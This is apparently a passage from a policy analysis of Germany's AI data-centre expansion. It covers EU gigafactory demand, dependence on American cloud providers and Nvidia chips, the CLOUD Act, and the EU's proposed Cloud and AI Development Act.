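Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung based their 2025 scenarios on demand for gigafactories rather than the number of chips. According to the German government, they found that demand was uncertain for three kinds of work: pre-training, which teaches a new model from huge amounts of data; post-training, which improves or adapts a finished model; and inference, which runs a model for users.

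A gigafactory has a clear advantage only for the largest pre-training jobs, which need tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Many companies can adapt an existing model with far fewer chips, and operators can spread inference across several smaller data centres close to their users. If most European companies adapt models that others have trained, they will need a lot of computing power but have little reason to put 100,000 chips in one place.

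Bitkom's 2026 survey, in which most experts expected Germany mainly to train smaller models, also suggests that a gigafactory may be too big for European demand. The KI Bundesverband has asked for Europeans to get priority access, which suggests it is worried that large foreign customers could take up the capacity before start-ups can afford it. A site could have both problems if it opens with more capacity than Europeans need and long-term tenants fill it within a few years.

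Open Future, a digital policy think tank, called the programme a risky bet because the customers with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are probably the same technology companies on which the EU wants to depend less. Public buyers and hyperscalers would use the computing capacity at first, and European companies would have to replace the hyperscalers later. Bidders must present a plan with dates for this transition, but they cannot force European companies to buy.

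Open Future also argues that building such large sites steers European AI towards methods that need them. Money spent on a gigafactory cannot go to smaller data centres or more efficient models. This objection would apply even if the site were fully used, because cheap capacity can create demand.

Supporters can point to Telekom's site in Munich, which opened in February 2026. Abolhassan said in November that it was sold out. Its customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck and the robotics company Agile Robots, and developers are training the German language model Soofi there. Telekom is doubling the number of high-performance chips for almost €250 million, which will bring the site to 20 megawatts, and is planning a third stage. Abolhassan said he had enough interested customers to fill another six or seven floors.

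This is better evidence than the 76 expressions of interest from 2025, which came mainly from groups that wanted to build gigafactories rather than from customers who wanted to use them. It also shows that German industrial companies will pay for AI computing in Germany. But filling a 20-megawatt site does not prove that there are enough customers for a 150-megawatt one, and interested companies do not always sign contracts. Telekom can also expand the Munich site in stages, without risking billions on demand several years ahead.

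The two-stage tender reduces the risk in a similar way. The first stage of a large gigafactory would use 20 to 50 megawatts, or 1 to 2.5 times as much as the enlarged Munich site. If that capacity sells quickly, banks will have better evidence that the rest is worth financing. If it does not, the EU can withhold second-stage funding, although the consortium may already have paid for land, buildings and a grid connection sized for the whole project.

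Höttges said that Germany needs one or more gigafactories, although Telekom itself does not, and that the company wants to build one for the country if it can make money from it. This is reasonable for a company, but it means that a national need for computing is not enough to get a gigafactory built. Customers have to commit to buying the computing capacity, or the state has to cover more of the risk.

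### What one gigafactory would add

EuroHPC's power figures allow a rough comparison with the 1.5 gigawatts of AI capacity that Germany has to add by 2030:

| Project | Power (MW) | Share of the 1.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Medium site, first stage | 15–30 | 1–2% |
| Large site, first stage | 20–50 | 1–3% |
| Medium site, full size | 120 | 8% |
| Large site, full size | 150 | 10% |

Germany would need ten large gigafactories to meet its AI target through gigafactories alone, while the EU plans three for the whole Union. All seven planned sites together would supply 930 megawatts, or 62% of the capacity Germany wants to add.

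The German contribution could be smaller than the table shows. EuroHPC's definition of IT load includes cooling and other supporting equipment, which the German figures exclude. If the 150 megawatts include this overhead and the site has a PUE of 1.2, its computers can use 125 megawatts, or about 8% of the required growth. EuroHPC also accepts a lower IT load if the bidder can justify it, for instance because newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

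A large gigafactory would supply a tenth or less of the megawatts the government needs, but its effect on computing power would be much larger. Telekom said its first 10,000 chips in Munich raised Germany's AI computing power by about half. If that is right and each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the country had the equivalent of roughly 75,000 H100s once the site opened. A large gigafactory would add at least 100,000, more than doubling the total.

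## Dependence on American cloud providers and chips

If a German consortium wins an AI gigafactory, a German company will run it, but most of its chips will probably come from the American company Nvidia. Data centres in Germany commonly rely on American cloud services, American chips or both. The federal government wants to reduce dependence on American technology while doubling capacity, but it is counting on American investors for part of the expansion.

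### How large the dependence is

EU-based companies' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022, according to European Commission figures reported in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. In 2025, Synergy Research still put the European share at 15%, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about 70%. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, had about 2% each.

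The European companies have not shrunk, since a provider whose share halves in a market that grows sixfold still triples its sales. But the American companies can spread the cost of new services over far more customers. The German government concedes in the strategy that European alternatives sometimes cannot match the hyperscalers' range of services or their ability to grow with a customer. Switching providers is also difficult once a company has built its software around one provider's tools.

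Foreign companies reportedly run much of Germany's AI capacity, but the exact share is unclear. American companies run neither of the two largest known systems, JUPITER in Jülich and Telekom's site in Munich.

Both still use Nvidia chips, and the Munich site also has Nvidia's networking equipment and AI software, according to the company. The national supercomputing centre in Stuttgart uses chips from AMD, another American company. The government writes in its strategy that energy-saving European chips can hardly compete against "quasi-monopolies", and that Europe has no competitive processor cores or memory of its own.

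Software adds to the dependence. American firms dominate almost every major layer of software, according to a study for the European Parliament's industry committee cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Commission estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, about eleven times what Bitkom expects companies to invest in German data centres in 2026.

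### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Politicians and companies use "sovereign" for at least four different things:

| Meaning | Question | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where are the data and the machines? | Data leaves the EU, or a connection abroad fails |
| Ownership | Who controls the company that runs the service? | A foreign head office changes prices or ends the service |
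| Jurisdiction | Whose laws can force the company to act? | A foreign authority demands data or a cut-off |
| Technology | Who makes the chips and software? | Export bans, missing updates, hidden weaknesses |

Knowing who owns the building helps little in determining any of these except location. An American colocation company may own a hall in which a German bank runs its own locked and encrypted servers. The landlord controls the power supply but cannot read the bank's data. If Amazon rents a German-owned hall, an American company controls the cloud customers' data there.

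### How the CLOUD Act reaches data in Germany

The best-known legal risk is the US CLOUD (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that it did not cover data stored abroad. Congress then changed the law so that such warrants apply regardless of where the data is stored.

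Applied to files on a server in Frankfurt, it works like this:

1. Investigators working on a criminal case ask an American judge for a warrant. To get the content of emails or files, they must show probable cause.
2. They serve the warrant on the cloud provider. The customer may not learn of it.
3. The provider has to hand over the data if it is in its "possession, custody, or control". An American company that can retrieve the files from Frankfurt must do so.
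4. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order because it conflicts with foreign law. The act creates a special right to do this only for countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. In other cases the court weighs the two countries' interests under older case law.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order is not in itself a sufficient reason to transfer personal data. The order normally has to rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A US court can therefore penalise a provider for refusing to hand over data, while European regulators can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for complying.

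The CLOUD Act covers criminal investigations and does not permit bulk collection or require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. If a customer encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for archives, but databases and AI models need readable data, so the key must be available while they run. Some processors can shield the data during this time, but the customer then has to trust the company that designed the processor, which is usually American.

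A German owner does not remove the risk completely. Telekom controls T-Mobile US, SAP has a large American business and the Schwarz Group runs Lidl stores in the United States. Whether an American court could order one of these companies to produce data held in Germany would depend on how closely the company's American business is tied to its German cloud. The risk is lower than with Amazon or Microsoft, whose head offices are in the United States.

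American authorities seem to have rarely obtained European public bodies' data through American cloud providers. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

Sanctions are a separate danger because they can force a company to stop serving a customer. In 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court itself. Losing a service overnight could harm a hospital or a tax office more than having a file copied, and encryption cannot prevent that loss.

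### Does every new data centre help?

Wildberger told the press in March that every new data centre in Germany strengthens the country's digital sovereignty. The table tests this for four kinds of site:

| New site in Germany | Location | Ownership | Jurisdiction | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's own data centre | Yes | No | No | No |
| A German colocation hall rented by a hyperscaler | Yes | Building only | No | No |
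| A German cloud company's site with Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A public authority's own servers with open-source software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software only |

His claim is true for location if German customers use the site. Whether it is true for ownership and jurisdiction depends on who runs the computers. No site using today's AI hardware gives Germany control of the technology, because building more data centres does not change who designs the chips.

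Having data centres in Germany still gives the state some power over them. German authorities can inspect a site in Hesse and enforce German law against the company that runs it. In an emergency the state could try to take control, as it did in 2022 when it placed the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under trusteeship. But while a refinery can keep running with its existing staff and equipment, a cloud service needs constant software updates. If its control systems are abroad, holding the building may be of little use.

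A large American-run data centre in Germany could weaken the country's digital sovereignty if German companies move more of their work there and find it harder to leave. The effect depends on what they would have used otherwise. A company gains a little sovereignty if it moves from Amazon's data centre in Ireland to one in Frankfurt, but loses some if it gives up its own servers to move there.

### American clouds with European walls

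American companies have responded with products they call sovereign. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg is separate from its other cloud regions, and EU residents run it through German subsidiaries. Amazon says these employees have access to a copy of the source code, so they could keep the service running if its links to the rest of the world failed. Microsoft promised in 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland.

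These measures make a sudden cut-off less likely to succeed, but Amazon's American parent company still owns the subsidiary, and a court could conclude that the parent therefore controls the data. Much depends on whether the parent is technically able to reach the data, which customers cannot easily check.

SAP set up a subsidiary, Delos Cloud, to run Microsoft's cloud software for German authorities. Because the operator is German, Microsoft should have no data to hand over if it is served with an American warrant. But the software still comes from Microsoft. If the updates stopped, Delos could run the existing version for a while, though newly discovered security holes would stay open.

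For a public authority that already depends on Microsoft's office programs, this kind of arrangement is much less disruptive than replacing them. The authority also keeps using those programs, so its next contract is likely to be for Microsoft's software again.

### Welcoming investors and favouring Europeans

In the strategy, the government welcomes investment from countries outside the EU but mainly wants to strengthen German and European companies, including small firms and start-ups. It also wants the construction and operation of data centres to create more value in Europe.

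These aims can coexist while there is room for all providers. An American company's data centre provides work for German builders and suppliers of cooling equipment, so it creates local value without changing who controls the service. The government also counts the use of renewable power and waste heat as possible contributions to local value.

New transmission grid connections are unlikely before 2032, so grid capacity that goes to a hyperscaler is not available to a European competitor this decade. The transmission operators' new ranking of applications gives a quarter of its points for the applicant's ability to carry out the project, which should favour companies as rich as Microsoft and Google. The government has not proposed giving European cloud companies priority for connections.

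Reducing Germany's dependence on American companies could make its capacity target harder to reach. Under the high estimate, Google and Microsoft account for 38% of the capacity that the best-known projects could add by 2030. Capacity counts towards the target regardless of who owns it, so ministers who are judged by the total have good reason to welcome American companies.

The strategy is firmer about especially sensitive uses. It calls for critical components in a sovereign European cloud to come only from trustworthy manufacturers. It also recommends European clouds for systems that control energy networks and connected vehicles, to limit remote access by untrustworthy manufacturers from third countries. The government does not name any countries, and the strategy does not make the recommendation legally binding.

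### The state as a customer

The federal administration has spent years moving its scattered IT into state-run data centres. The government concedes that these could not always provide the flexibility and capacity that ministries needed. It now wants to use the cloud first for new administrative procedures and to combine state data centres with vetted commercial services. These services are to be European "where possible", which leaves room for American ones. The Digital Ministry is to agree a timetable for the move with the authorities concerned.

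In March, the government was running a tender for a separate sovereign cloud platform for AI. The platform is to serve public bodies, including the federal security agencies, and form part of the *Deutschland-Stack*, a planned set of shared technical building blocks for the German administration. The government wants open standards and interfaces, open-source components and several cloud providers instead of one.

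Using several providers helps only if an application can move between them. If an authority builds a program on a tool that only one provider offers, a contract with a second provider is of little use in an emergency. Open interfaces therefore matter more than the number of contracts, although preparing software to run on two providers' systems costs extra.

Companies were competing for this business before the cabinet adopted the strategy. Deutsche Telekom's *For a sovereign Germany* (2025) presents a joint offer with SAP for public institutions and security, under which Telekom supplies the physical infrastructure and SAP the development platform and applications. The two companies also used the name Deutschland-Stack. The offer runs on the Munich site, so it meets the tests of location and ownership, but it depends on Nvidia's chips. Telekom lists Perplexity, an American AI firm, as part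 of its "sovereign AI ecosystem".

The government also wants the state to act as an anchor customer, a buyer whose order is large and reliable enough for a supplier to invest. For example, a bank would more readily lend a European cloud company €100 million for a new data hall if a federal agency had signed a five-year contract for half the space. The company could then offer the other half to private customers.

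So far, the government has promised only to develop approaches to this on its "Digital Sovereignty" discussion platform. It has not set an amount or a share of federal cloud spending that suppliers could cite when seeking bank loans.

### Joint European projects

Most of the planned spending on new European technology runs through IPCEIs, or Important Projects of Common European Interest. These are cross-border projects for which the EU allows member states to pay more aid than usual. The strategy covers four:

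| Project | What Germany wants from it |
|---|---|
| Cloud technologies | Continued development of European cloud software and services |
| Artificial intelligence | A large shared AI model, training technology, open standards and first industrial uses |
| Edge computing | A network of small data centres close to users |
| Advanced chips | European AI chips, including chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine into one processor |

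The cloud project is the furthest along. In December 2023 the Commission allowed seven countries, including Germany, to support it with up to €1.2 billion. Amazon's investment programme in the Frankfurt region alone is about seven times as large. The European money pays for different things, namely research and first installations, but the hyperscalers can also fund research from their profits every year.

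The chip project aims to reduce the dependence on American chips, which no data centre operator can do alone. Developing a competitive AI chip takes years, and a chip designed in Europe would probably still be made in Asia. The plant that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make less advanced chips, mainly for cars and industry. Little of the AI capacity that Germany adds by 2030 is therefore likely to use European processors.

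The American government can also restrict the supply of chips. In January 2025 it announced limits on exports of AI chips that would have applied to many EU countries, though not to Germany. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. But German data centres had no supplier of similar chips that was not subject to American export law.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

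On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would give "sovereign cloud" a legal definition across the EU. The German government had called for common criteria of this kind in the strategy. The act defines four levels, mainly for services sold to public bodies:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU. Foreign-controlled providers must guarantee that they do not have to report unexploited security holes to a foreign state |
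| 2 | All operating staff in the EU as well, an EU security certificate, source-code audits of foreign software, and protection against foreign access and sanctions |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with exceptions for companies from approved countries |
| 4 | EU ownership and control without exceptions, a high-level security certificate and effective control of all software components |

Level 1 is largely about location. Its rule on security holes seems aimed mainly at China, which requires companies to report them to the state. Level 2 is meant to limit the reach of foreign law without banning foreign owners. Ownership becomes decisive at level 3, and control of the software does at level 4.

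#### What would change for public buyers

Every public body would have to require at least level 1, with very narrow exceptions. Member states would carry out risk assessments for services that help preserve public order, in sectors such as energy, health, transport and policing, and decide whether they need a higher level. The Commission argues that the most critical and sensitive data should be stored in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

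Few services would need the highest level. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts this level, which includes defence, at roughly 1%. Warso and Irion (2026) write in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a critical study for the think tank Open Future, that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. If both figures refer to the same total, levels 2 and 3 would cover the remaining 29%.

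Public buyers would also have to consider "Union added value", such as research done in the EU or hardware designed or made there. The explanatory text suggests at most 15 out of 120 points for this. Suppose two companies bid for a contract:

| | American bidder | European bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality (up to 105 points) | 98 | 90 |
| Union added value (up to 15 points) | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 101 | 103 |

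The European company wins although its offer is slightly worse on price and quality, but it would have lost if it had scored 85 instead of 90. The rule can decide a close contest but cannot make up for a large gap in quality. American companies could also earn more of these points by moving research or production to Europe.

Member states would have to aim to give at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes another measure, a "EuroCloud Federation" through which public bodies could share their own cloud capacity. This would help small authorities that cannot afford a sovereign service alone.

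Private companies, which buy most cloud services, would remain largely free to choose their providers. Operators of essential services such as power grids could carry out similar risk assessments, and the Commission could later make these compulsory in certain sectors.

#### Faster permits for everyone

The act would also address the shortage of data centres by requiring each member state to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where authorities decide on permits within 12 months. This would go further than Germany's plan for preferred areas, which has no legal force yet. Former industrial land would get preference over open countryside.

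American companies could also build in these zones. The proposal has the same tension as the German strategy, because it would help hyperscalers open sites faster while excluding them from the most sensitive public contracts.

#### The objections from both sides

Warso and Irion expect the act to preserve the status quo. They point out that level 2 would still admit "sovereign" clouds involving American hyperscalers, and that the assessment leaves out hardware, so an operator could meet level 4 with a data centre full of Nvidia chips. They also object that a public body could not apply the stricter levels to work outside the category of public order, which would make the framework an upper limit rather than the minimum standard they want.

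Warso and Irion also worry about the exception at level 3. The Commission could approve a foreign country after the act is in force, and a government under pressure from Washington might lobby it to do so. The country would have to meet several conditions, including that it cannot force cloud providers to disrupt their services. The United States would struggle to meet that condition under its current sanctions law. Warso and Irion want a public consultation before any such decision.

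On the day the proposal appeared, the technology industry association CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, criticised it from the opposite position in Peters (2026), *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. CCIA's members would lose business under the act, but the warning about fragmentation has some substance because member states would assess risks themselves. A hospital service might need level 2 in Germany and level 3 in France. Inside Global Tech also expects some authorities to delay moving to the cloud until they know which level applies.

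#### Where the act stands

The act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council of the EU must both approve it, and Covington's lawyers expect the sovereignty levels to be among the hardest points to negotiate. In November, Parliament presented a report aimed at reducing dependence on foreign cloud and AI, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Level 2 also relies on an unfinished EU certification scheme for cloud services. Governments have argued since 2020 about whether that scheme should exclude companies subject to foreign law.

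Even if the negotiators agree in 2027, authorities will need time to assess their services and existing contracts will continue, so the rules will probably have little effect on demand for European data centres before 2030. Companies may react sooner if they expect the rules, as Amazon and Microsoft already have with their European products.

### The agreement with Nvidia

The German government has moved closer to Nvidia, the most important American supplier. At an investment summit in Berlin on 19 October 2026, two ministries signed a declaration of intent with the company to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants, according to ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026). *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), published on the official site deutschland.de just before the signing, reported that about a dozen German companies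 were expected to take part, including Siemens, the carmaker Audi and the AI company Black Forest Labs.

Days earlier, *Bericht* (2026), a news item on FinanzNachrichten.de, had reported that the government planned to invest a three-digit number of millions of euros, so at least €100 million. That would be more than the €80 million that the 2027 draft budget sets aside for the European edge computing network.

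Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the partnership as a way for Germany to keep its knowledge and warned against giving knowledge and value away to other countries, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bundesregierung und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben* (2026). Nvidia says it has invested almost $1 billion in Germany so far.

This sales pitch has a reasonable argument behind it. Germany has little chance of catching up with Nvidia in chips soon, but its manufacturers have decades of data on how machines and factories behave. If German companies turn that data into AI models they own, they could earn more than they would by making a second-rate processor. German industry already uses foreign components in many successful products.

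The risk is that the models work well only with Nvidia's chips and software. A company would then own its model but could not move it without expensive changes, so Nvidia could charge more. A declaration of intent is normally not binding, so the contracts that follow will have to settle who owns the models and the data, and whether the models can run on other hardware.

### How much independence is worth paying for

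The Greens regard American control of data centres as a question of political power. In *Souverän gegen Big Tech*, a paper of 27 August 2026, their parliamentary group leader Katharina Dröge argues that a handful of companies could come to dominate AI infrastructure as they already dominate online platforms. The paper calls for an alliance with like-minded democracies and protection against kill switches, hidden functions that let a manufacturer turn off a component remotely. Dröge also opposes investment agreements that would stop a future government from regulating or taxing the companies.

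Meeting that last demand would require little of Germany and would protect its right to make its own rules. A state that gives up that right in return for a data centre has lost sovereignty by any definition. Enforcing competition law and requiring open interfaces, which Dröge also wants, would make it easier for customers to leave a provider. Germany could do both without first building its own hyperscaler.

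Her proposal to require a minimum share of European-made components in the medium term is more difficult. Buildings and their technical equipment made up only 22% of the investment in German data centres in 2025. Even if all of it had gone to European manufacturers, a quota of 30% of total spending would have required European servers, storage or network equipment as well. At AI sites, computers take a larger share of the budget. A quota limited to cooling, power supply and network equipment would be achievable sooner, but it would leave out chips, where the dependence is greatest.

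Defenders of the American companies can argue that waiting for European equivalents would also do harm. German firms compete with rivals in countries where the newest AI services are available at once. If Germany made its firms wait, some would fall behind and others would buy the same American service from a data centre abroad, where German authorities have even less influence. The hyperscalers also spend heavily on security. Criminals and foreign spies may pose a greater risk to customers of a small European provider with weaker defences than American warrants pose to customers of a hyperscaler.

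The strength of this argument depends on the use. A manufacturer that designs packaging with an American AI service can switch, at some cost, if the service ends. A police database or a power grid's control system cannot be unavailable for months while the authorities look for a replacement. For such uses, it makes sense to pay more for a European operator and to keep a tested alternative ready. Paying the same premium for every public website would use up money the state needs for these few essential systems.
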